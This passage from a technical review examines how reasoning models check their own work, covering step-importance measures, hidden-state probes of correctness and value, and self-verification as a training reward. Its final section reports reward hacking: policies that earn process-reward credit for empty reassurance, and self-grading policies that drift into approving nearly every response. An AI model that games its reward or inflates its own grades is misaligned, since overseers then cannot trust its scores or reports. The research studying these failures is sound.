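The 67.1% suggests that the model can often repair an early error once it has a reason to look for one, so noticing the error may be the harder part. It does not measure spontaneous self-correction, because the doubt was already in the prompt. The sharp drop in later solutions may occur because the model is worse at correcting itself once it has finished a solution, or because the errors, which were all near the beginning, are too far back in the text.

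Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that solutions after the first do more harm than good. They examined Qwen3-8B's attempts on AIME 2025, excluding those where the first solution and the later ones were both right. Later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.5% of the remaining attempts and corrected a wrong one in 5.4%.

This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' result for the same model on the same problems, where stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. Definitions may explain part of the conflict, because a check directly after the first answer counts as a reflection for Kang and colleagues but probably belongs to the first solution for Jiang and colleagues. The settings also differed. Qwen3-8B averaged 22,998 tokens per problem in one study and 12,490 in the other, so a tighter length limit may have left later solutions unfinished.

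### Do changes of strategy help?

Some checks lead a model to abandon its approach, as in DeepSeek's famous "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes improve accuracy. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model with GRPO and saved more than a million chains of thought from different stages of training. GPT-4o marked about 6.3% of the chains as containing a switch in strategy partway through, after a cue such as "wait".

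The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered correctly in 2.6% of chains with a switch and 16.4% of chains without one. This comparison exaggerates the harm because more than four-fifths of the switches occurred in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved with or without a switch. The results for the separate tasks are more informative. The last column compares chains for the same problem and adjusts for sampling randomness.

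| Task | Chains with a switch | Accuracy without a switch | Accuracy with a switch | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points, not significant |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 0 |

In mathematics, comparing chains on the same problem removes more than half of the gap, so the gap arose largely because the model switched more often on hard problems. The remaining 8.3 points do not show that switching is harmful, because switching makes most sense when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose a slip lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1 and a new strategy raises it to 0.4. Chains with a switch will then succeed less often than chains that never went wrong, even though switching made success four times as likely.

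The results also come mainly from weak reasoners. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. The study did include R1, whose chains were right 20.4% of the time with a switch and 54.3% without one. But the best models solve more than 95% of these problems under normal conditions, so the test's prompts or length limits probably lowered R1's accuracy.

Reconsideration did help when the researchers prompted it. They reran each problem with a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" added to the prompt, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The paper presents this as a benefit of intervening when the model is uncertain, but the 8.41-point gain is an average over all the MATH-500 chains. It measures uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The paper reports larger gains for the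 most uncertain fifth of chains, whereas spontaneous switches were not reliably helpful even there.

The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. These were about 23% of the initially wrong answers and about 23% of the initially right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points. A stronger model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but a general instruction to reconsider is still risky without some sign of which answers are wrong. The main comparison also lacks a second pass with a neutral prompt, so it does not separate the effect of the cue from the effect of trying again.

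### Altering one step at a time

Counting changes and comparing chains can only suggest what a step does. An experiment can alter the step and measure the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this with the True-Thinking Score (TTS). They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately by adding the words "The final result is", and record the probability it gives to the answer it had originally reached. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too:

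necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

TTS = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)/2

Suppose a model correctly calculates that 12 × 15 is 180 and then checks the result in a second step. These invented probabilities illustrate how that check could score.

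| Earlier steps | Verification intact | Verification altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 (necessity) |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

The verification is unnecessary here because the calculation was already right. But if the calculation had been wrong, the model's answer would have followed the verification, so the step gets a TTS of 0.25. This score comes from the sufficiency term, which counts a redundant check that works as a backup. If the verification had no effect on the answer in either row, the score would be 0.

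The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps.

These shares probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the model has to answer immediately after each step. Early in a long solution, it may be unable to guess the answer, so its confidence is near zero whether or not the step is intact. The step then scores near zero even if everything later depends on it. The higher average scores of later steps fit this explanation. The same problem affects checks such as "let me test this with a small case", because TTS doesn't measure their effect on what the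 model writes next, which is the main way they could steer a solution.

The score also differs from an advantage because it measures the size of a step's effect on the answer the model gave, whether that answer is right or wrong, and ignores the sign of the effect. A step that misleads the model can therefore score as high as one that corrects an error.

To support the score, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains, and the model could still answer most of the problems it had solved before. But the remaining text included later steps that the model had written with the help of the removed ones. They avoided this problem in a training experiment, which fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains shortened in the same way. The fine-tuned model solved new MATH problems as accurately as before, at 88%, using an average of 488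 tokens instead of 732. That is a saving of a third, although the paper reports it as 66%. At least some low-scoring steps therefore seem to be unnecessary.

The researchers also tested cases in which the model had ignored a correct check. They altered the earlier steps to lead to a wrong answer, left the self-verification intact, and selected cases in which the model followed the altered steps. They then pushed the model's internal activations on the verification towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. At best, this made the model give the right answer in about 51% of the cases, so it could use the check it had ignored. Some of the 51% may be a side effect of disturbing the activations, since random adjustments also changed between 21% and 77% of the answers in a related test.

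### Cutting the chain short

A check cannot change the answer if the model has already settled on it before it starts to write. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the chain off at every possible point. If the chain has T tokens, let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the average difference between the two:

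CIR = (1/T) × Σ over k from 1 to T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart, up to a maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms. If the full chain gives the answer a probability of 0.95, a shortened chain that gives it 0.90 contributes less than 0.01, and one that gives it 0.20 contributes about 0.48. A CIR near zero means the model would have given much the same answer however early the chain was cut.

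The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough for a reader, rather than the model, to work out the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer, and 0 otherwise. A chain can pass even if it omits some steps, so a low average indicates very vague reasoning.

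The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 reasoning tasks, including geometry, small sudokus and matrix manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

To test whether the chains were needed, the team trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with a chain of thought, with an average difference of about 5 points. On the other tasks, the model trained with a chain of thought scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that CIR detects a real difference between the tasks, because the direct-answer comparison does not depend on cutting any chains.

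These results apply most clearly to small models on short tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model may learn to rotate a small matrix without writing anything down, but even a much larger model probably could not solve an AIME problem that way. CIR also measures the chain as a whole, so a chain can score high because its calculation matters, even if every check in it is useless.

Two changes to training raised CIR. On eight of the tasks with the lowest scores, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations written by o3-mini, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. CIR then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. In a separate experiment, they added CIR itself to the outcome reward. This made the answer depend more on the reasoning, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model may be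 able to earn some of the CIR reward by becoming less certain of the answer until the end of the chain, though the researchers did find more concrete intermediate steps in the chains.

### Blocking the word "wait"

Preventing checks and measuring any loss in accuracy comes closest to the ideal test. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this without retraining in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They found that the first word of a reflection usually had a lower probability when the reflection merely affirmed earlier work. They therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it was below a threshold.

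At the best threshold for each of five reasoning models, responses became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy on four problem sets changed by −0.7 to +0.7 points. The team chose these thresholds after seeing the results, which makes the trade-off look slightly better than it is. Even so, models appear able to omit many hesitant checks with little loss of accuracy.

The results differ by difficulty when the threshold is 0.9, which blocks all but the most confident uses of the word.

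| Model | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, "wait" mostly blocked | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, "wait" mostly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 28.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.8 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 66.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3 | 76.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4 | 78.8 | 96.4 | 95.6 |

All five models did worse on the AIME 2024 problems, by an average of 2.9 points, while the average loss on MATH-500 was 0.4. Any one of the AIME drops could be noise, because the test has only 30 problems and each model attempted each problem eight times. But if blocking the word had no effect, all five scores would fall only about 3% of the time.

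Removing checks probably lowers scores more than these results show, because the models could still begin a check with another phrase. Liu and colleagues think the models kept many of the necessary checks this way. Kang and colleagues' early stopping, which cut off all further text, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on every set of problems, by between 3.0 and 5.8 points.

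## Do a model's hidden states carry a value estimate that its text does not state?

Many of the checks that reasoning models write change nothing. One possible reason is that the model's internal state already reflects whether the answer is right. At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the later layers turn it into a prediction of the next token. Researchers look for information in hidden states with a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the text from these numbers. The simplest probe is linear. It weights the hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability:

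P(answer is right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

### Probing answers in the middle of the reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed QwQ-32B and five distilled R1 models. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and merged the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. Another language model labeled each intermediate answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the known answer. The probe predicted this label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. In many cases the best probe was linear.

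The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The third column shows the accuracy of giving every answer the more common verdict. It is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Problem set | Probe accuracy | Always the more common verdict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | about 71% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH | 80% | about 70% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
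| AIME | 85% | about 88% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic, logic puzzles | 62% | about 55% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's scores and the share of answers that are right. If 75% of the answers with scores near 0.8 are right, the gap for that group is 0.05.

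Accuracy alone can mislead, as the AIME row shows. Only about 12% of those answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have been more accurate than using the probe, although the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. Similarly, QwQ-32B's probe was 83% accurate on GSM8K because it accepted nearly every answer. The strongest result was 91% accuracy on AIME for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where about half the answers were right, but this test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

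The probe was well calibrated when its training problems resembled the test problems. But on AIME, the Llama model's probe had a calibration error of 0.25 when trained on GSM8K and 0.28 when trained on MATH. A score of 0.9 therefore can't be read as a 90% probability on harder problems.

### Letting the probe decide when to stop

A probe can reduce token use by ending the reasoning once an intermediate answer scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had an accuracy of 88.6% without early stopping. A threshold of 0.9 left accuracy unchanged and used 19% fewer tokens, while 0.85 used 24% fewer and gave 88.2%. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers used a similar number of tokens to the 0.8 threshold but gave only about 82.5%, so the probe evidently distinguishes which answers need more work.

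The paper concludes that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. The savings don't establish that failure. The model tested learned by imitating R1's long solutions, so it may continue past a right answer because its training examples did. It could still use the information for something else, such as choosing its final answer.

### Hidden-state scorers against full-size PRMs

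Probes can also choose among finished solutions. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with no trainable parameters. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer, and averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. It accepts a new solution whose difference is closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for incorrect ones, and it ranks solutions by their distance from the average for correct solutions.

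Converted to problems solved out of 60 on AIME 2024 and 2025, the results of choosing from 64 solutions are as follows.

| Selection rule | Nemotron 1.5B | Polaris 4B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 28 | 48 | 52 |
| DeepConf, based on token probabilities | 26 | 46 | 54 |
| CLUE's top-ranked solution | 32 | 48 | 52 |
| Majority vote among CLUE's top 16 | 34 | 49 | 54 |
| Perfect selection | 42 | 53 | 56 |

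The gain is substantial only for the smallest model. Liang and colleagues also compared CLUE with GPT-4o as a judge of single solutions, and CLUE was more accurate in every test. But GPT-4o is a weak baseline. In a test on questions from physics, law and other subjects, CLUE judged 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly and GPT-4o judged 54.0% correctly. Based on the paper's counts of right and wrong solutions, always giving the more common verdict would have scored about 68%. The paper doesn't compare CLUE with a PRM, or with a rule based on solution length, which might also separate successes from failures.

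Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, do make the comparison with a PRM. Their hidden-state reward model reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step, passes the sequence through a small transformer with about 2 million parameters, and outputs one score for the solution. It learns from 64 solutions to each training problem. For every pair of a correct solution with score s₁ and an incorrect one with score s₂, the loss is

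log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

The loss compares only solutions to the same problem, so the model cannot reduce it by learning which problems are easy.

The table gives average Best-of-8 accuracy across four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The simple rules include choosing the shortest or most probable solution.

| Problem set | HSRM | Best simple rule for each model | HSRM against Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM |
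|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 91.3% | Nearly level |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 84.3% | Behind |
| OlympiadBench | 49.5% | 48.3% | Behind |
| AIME | 16.8% | 16.8% | Furthest behind |

HSRM does almost as well as the PRM only on the easiest set, where there is little room to improve. Its lead over the simple rules is also small, though Li and Zhu made this a hard comparison by picking the best rule for each model and problem set after seeing the results. HSRM's clear advantage is that scoring takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than running the PRM on the text, because the model has already computed the hidden states while writing the solution.

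A capable verifier can apparently recover at least as much from a solution's text as HSRM does from hidden states, since Qwen's PRM uses only the text and matches or beats HSRM. On GSM8K solutions from the smallest Qwen3 model, a text-only verifier of about HSRM's size chose a correct solution for 82.2% of problems, compared with 86.3% for HSRM, but it had to learn to interpret mathematics from scratch. The hidden states mainly provide the information in a form that a very small scorer can use.

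All these methods are explicit scorers built from supplied correctness labels, including the 20,000 used to compute CLUE's two averages, and the labels determine what the score measures. A PRM like Qwen's also has a small network on top of a language model's hidden states. It differs mainly in that its training also adjusts the language model, and that this model did not write the solution. A probe's success therefore shows that an outside scorer can be small if it has access to the policy's hidden states, but not that the policy scores its own steps.

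### Hard problems or bad solutions?

Like a critic, a probe can score well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate AUC over all problems together, so their results reflect both this ability and the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

Li and Zhu separate the two for HSRM by also calculating AUC within each problem. In their comparison of network designs, HSRM's within-problem AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.54 to 0.60 on MATH-500, depending on the Qwen3 model. The MATH-500 figures are only slightly better than guessing. The drop from the probe study's 0.84 suggests that problem difficulty explains a good part of what probes predict, and this part is no use for credit assignment. The drop doesn't directly measure how much difficulty contributes, because the two studies used different models and training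 data.

### An answer's correctness is not a prefix's value

Most of these scores estimate whether an answer the model has already reached is correct, whereas step value also includes the chance that the model will later correct a wrong answer.

With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, HSRM's within-problem AUC on MATH-500 was 0.672 when it read the whole chain of thought and the final answer, but 0.884 when it read only the text after the thinking ended. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a temporary error or doubt that the model later resolves. Such a state could accurately reflect the current step without predicting the outcome well.

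Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict correctness before an answer was complete. They trained it on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states at the ends of earlier paragraphs to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the answer, 69% halfway and 74% just before it, compared with a peak of 79%. About 70% of the answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would score about 70%. The early figures are therefore weak evidence that the hidden states predict correctness in advance, though accuracy can understate how well a probe ranks answers. The probe also predicts the correctness of the next answer rather than the final one, so even a perfect probe would not account for later corrections.

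### Units that track expected reward

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) look for step value directly. They report two kinds of unit, value neurons and dopamine neurons, where a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's hidden state. The names refer to brain cells that encode expected reward and errors in predicting it, but the comparison covers only what the units predict.

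To find value neurons, the team trained a probe V on hidden states throughout each response. Training reduced the squared difference between each estimate and the next, and between the last estimate and the final reward of 1 or 0. A critic learns the same way, but the probe reads the policy's own hidden states. The team then removed the hidden-state coordinates that the probe weighted least. Predictions barely worsened even when fewer than 1% of the coordinates remained, and these remaining coordinates are the value neurons.

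The tests of these predictions cover only the start and end of a response. At the final token, when the answer is already complete, AUC was mostly above 0.8. Before the first token, AUC averaged 0.67 over four models and two problem sets, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for asking the model to state its confidence. For one of the four models, question length predicted success better than the hidden states did on both sets. The prediction before the first token is a true value estimate, since nothing has been written yet, but it estimates the value of the question rather than of any step.

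The dopamine neurons are closer to what credit assignment requires. Xu and colleagues used sampled continuations to estimate the advantage of each paragraph. They then trained a second probe to predict that advantage from the hidden states within the paragraph, and a small share of coordinates was again enough.

The predictions are rough. For paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and sampled advantages was 0.28 (1 would be a perfect ordering), averaged over the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15, and most steps change the value very little. The method also rescales each coordinate by its mean and spread over the whole response, so an early paragraph's score depends partly on the text that follows it.

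Even rough predictions helped guide a search. At each paragraph, the model generated four candidates and continued from the one with the highest predicted advantage. Average accuracy on MATH-500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the candidates and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. A probe trained on MATH-500 also transferred to GSM8K, where it raised a Llama model's accuracy from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%. The comparison did not include a separately trained PRM.

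### Does the model use this information?

A probe can find information in hidden states that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect. Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved MATH-500 problems. They repeated this for four early layers and several ways of choosing the coordinates.

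| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random coordinates | 74.6% |
| Coordinates most important to a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Coordinates with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Coordinates selected by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

The team removed the value neurons in one layer to test whether this harmed reasoning specifically. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by only +3.6 and −3.0 points.

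This is weaker evidence of a value estimate than it looks, because recalling a fact takes a few tokens and solving a problem takes hundreds. Suppose the damage causes a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, whatever the task. Then 98% of ten-token answers would survive, but only 37% of 500-token solutions. The control with the next-token probe is also puzzling, because removing the coordinates most important to that probe did no harm, even though the model cannot work without predicting tokens. A coordinate's importance to a probe is therefore a poor guide to its importance to the model, and the value neurons may matter for some reason other than the value they predict. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds: a probe trained on different rollouts might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually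 large activations. They also thank Nell Watson for a pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

Shifting the estimate would be a better test than deleting it. If the model uses these units as a value estimate, lowering the estimate after a correct step should make the model check or backtrack more often, and raising it after an error should make the model continue. Xu and colleagues propose this kind of steering as future work. In the closest existing experiment, Zhao and colleagues adjusted activations to make a model follow checks it had ignored. This changed how much a written check affected the answer, but the experiment did not test whether an internal estimate of success affects whether the model writes a check.

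### Where does the information come from?

Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces this information. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe worked much worse on an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model than on the version distilled from R1, and suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. Liang and colleagues instead credit reinforcement learning, because it penalizes wrong solutions, while models trained by imitation see only right ones. As evidence, they report that models trained by reinforcement learning ranked other models' solutions better, but the gains amount to one AIME problem in thirty. Imitation also seems sufficient, since five of the six models with successful probes were distilled.

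Some of the information was probably present before either kind of training. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a base Qwen model with those in two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Of the neurons selected in either the base model or the trained version, 28% were selected in both for one version and 29% for the other, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. As with written checks, reinforcement learning appears to build on something the base model already had.

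## What happens when a model's own verdict becomes the reward?

Probes and prompts can both extract a model's verdict on its own answer. Using that verdict as the training reward would remove the need for a separate PRM and allow training on problems without a known answer. But self-verification would lose a protection it has when training rewards only the final answer.

### Why an unrewarded verdict is hard to game

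If two rollouts end with the same wrong answer and one adds "I have checked this and it is correct", an outcome-only reward gives both 0. Under this reward, a check can affect the score only by changing what the policy writes next, so training weakly favours accurate checks and gives no credit for reassurance alone. A PRM may score the same claim highly, and policies have earned reward this way for text that did not help solve the problem.

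The answer checker is still vulnerable, because the reward depends on it. Arunkumar and colleagues, whose models explained access decisions, compared an exact checker with seven that each had a single defect, such as applying an outdated access rule or leaving the judgement to a language model. Defects that kept the rollouts in the right order did no harm, including the use of a language model judge. Overrating every rollout by the same amount, for example, leaves GRPO's credit unchanged.

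Whether a policy can learn to exploit a verdict depends on how the verdict is used in training, not on whether the model produced it. If a system rewards a rollout for containing "this is correct", training pushes the policy to write that every time. A policy cannot learn to exploit a PRM that only ranks its solutions after training has ended.

### Better answers or laxer grading

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a model's own verdicts as its reward. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. A grader answered the questions for each response, and the reward depended on the share of "yes" answers. In the self-verified version, the same weights wrote and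 graded the responses.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and ρ(y) the grade it gives. After a small update,

change in average reward ≈ Σ Δπ(y) × ρ(y) + Σ π(y) × Δρ(y)

The first sum is the gain from writing more of the responses that already get high grades, and the second is the gain from grading the same responses more generously. The second sum is zero when the grader is separate and fixed.

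Suppose the policy meets 60% of the requirements and, when grading itself, approves all of those and 20% of the ones it didn't meet. The average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the policy learns to meet 70% of the requirements, the reward rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If it instead learns to approve 40% of the unmet requirements, the reward also rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Laxer grading is probably easier to learn, because the habit of answering "yes" works for every instruction.

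Dash and colleagues call the end of this process always-yes collapse. The grader approves almost everything, so every response earns nearly the full reward and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The policy and grader also share blind spots, which adds to the risk because the responses the model is most likely to write may also be the ones it overrates most. QwQ-32B and R1 showed the same weakness, accepting about a fifth of their own wrong solutions to hard problems.

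The table gives scores on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

| Grader during training | Updates | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| The initial policy, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
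| A program that checks the true requirements | 200 | 87.2 |

In the run graded by the fixed initial policy, the model was still grading itself, as in the failed run, but training could not change the grader, and the score did not move. This suggests that the failure came from training the grader rather than from self-grading as such. The two runs differ in length, however, so the score might still decline more slowly with the fixed grader. Keeping the grader fixed stops its grading from becoming laxer, but the policy still learns nothing from a grader that judges no better than it does.

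The safeguards in the self-graded run work in three ways. The policy grades every item several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". The policy also trains as a grader, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which it labels by a clear majority of its votes. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item. The training objective is

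total = reward for responses + λ₁ × grading accuracy − λ₂ × "yes" votes on failed responses

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the policy scored 74.8. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6, adding the policy's own recent responses raised it to 76.3, and eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0. Each gain is about four prompts out of 541, so it is uncertain how much each safeguard contributed. The runs also ended after 100 updates, a quarter of the length of the run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold for longer. The safeguards also reintroduce ground truth, because someone has to supply the labelled grading examples.

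### When majority votes can replace checked answers

A model can also give a verdict by voting. The policy samples a group of solutions to a question, and each one earns a reward if its final answer is the most common in the group. Training changes this verdict too, and a policy that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full reward. Even so, training on votes often works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite TTRL, a method of this kind that raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

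This is puzzling because a vote on one problem only returns the answer the policy already favours. Wilson and colleagues explain it by looking at the whole batch. All the problems in a batch change the same weights, and in their measurements a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the total damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

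Suppose 64 problems in a batch of 256 have a wrong majority answer, and each error pushes the weights by one unit. The pushes add up to 64 units if they all have the same direction, but only about √64 = 8 units if their directions are unrelated, because they partly cancel. The pushes from correct labels share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch once the batch is large enough. With four times as many problems, the sum of unrelated errors doubles while the correct signal roughly quadruples. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors, but not of shared ones.

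To test this, the team calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. The table's last column gives the cosine of the angle between each reward's average update and the average update from checked answers, estimated for a very large batch. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means the reward pushes the policy away from correct answers. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The model is Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any reinforcement learning.

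| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Checked answers, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Checked answers, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by the policy's confidence | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.98 |

The length-based flips marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They did far more damage than the same number of random flips because they favoured short responses on every problem. Random flips weaken the expected update without changing its direction. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one, so flipping 20% of labels at random leaves 60% of its strength. Majority voting agreed with checked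 answers about as closely in the four other models the team tested.

By this account, always-yes grading is so harmful because the same error inflates the reward on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues measured the learned reward model's agreement at 0.98, an angle of only 11 degrees, on an untrained policy. That looks reassuring by comparison, but the agreement would presumably fall if the policy began to hack the reward.

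Training on votes gave worse final results than training on checked answers, even though single updates matched in direction. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with each method. After 20 updates, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with checked answers. The accuracy of the majority answer from 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with checked answers. So voting mostly made the policy give its favoured answer more consistently, though it also corrected some of those answers. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times as many as sampling again without training would produce.

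The reward also showed early signs of inflation. In the run trained on votes, the gap between the reward and the true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while in the other run it stayed at 9 to 10. The errors from successive updates overlapped slightly more than expected by chance. Wilson and colleagues note that other teams have seen training on votes improve a model and then collapse. They expect votes to fail where a model has the same misconception about many problems, or where training returns to the same problems until errors accumulate.

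### Rewarding verdicts for being accurate

A model's verdict can count towards the reward without encouraging the model to overrate its answers if the reward depends on whether the verdict is true. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way. At each update, the policy answers a set of problems and a program marks the answers right or wrong. The policy then sees a problem with one of its own answers and is rewarded for judging that answer correctly, but not for solving problems. Half the answers in every batch are right, so a policy that always said "correct" would get only half the possible reward.

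The resulting models solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. The figures are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

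The largest model needed only about a quarter of the tokens, but its average combines results that differ widely between benchmarks. Training to judge gave it lower accuracy than training to solve on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%) but higher accuracy on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%). For the smallest model, training to solve is also a weak baseline. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 to only 54.2%, from the 52.2% that the untrained model reached with majority voting.

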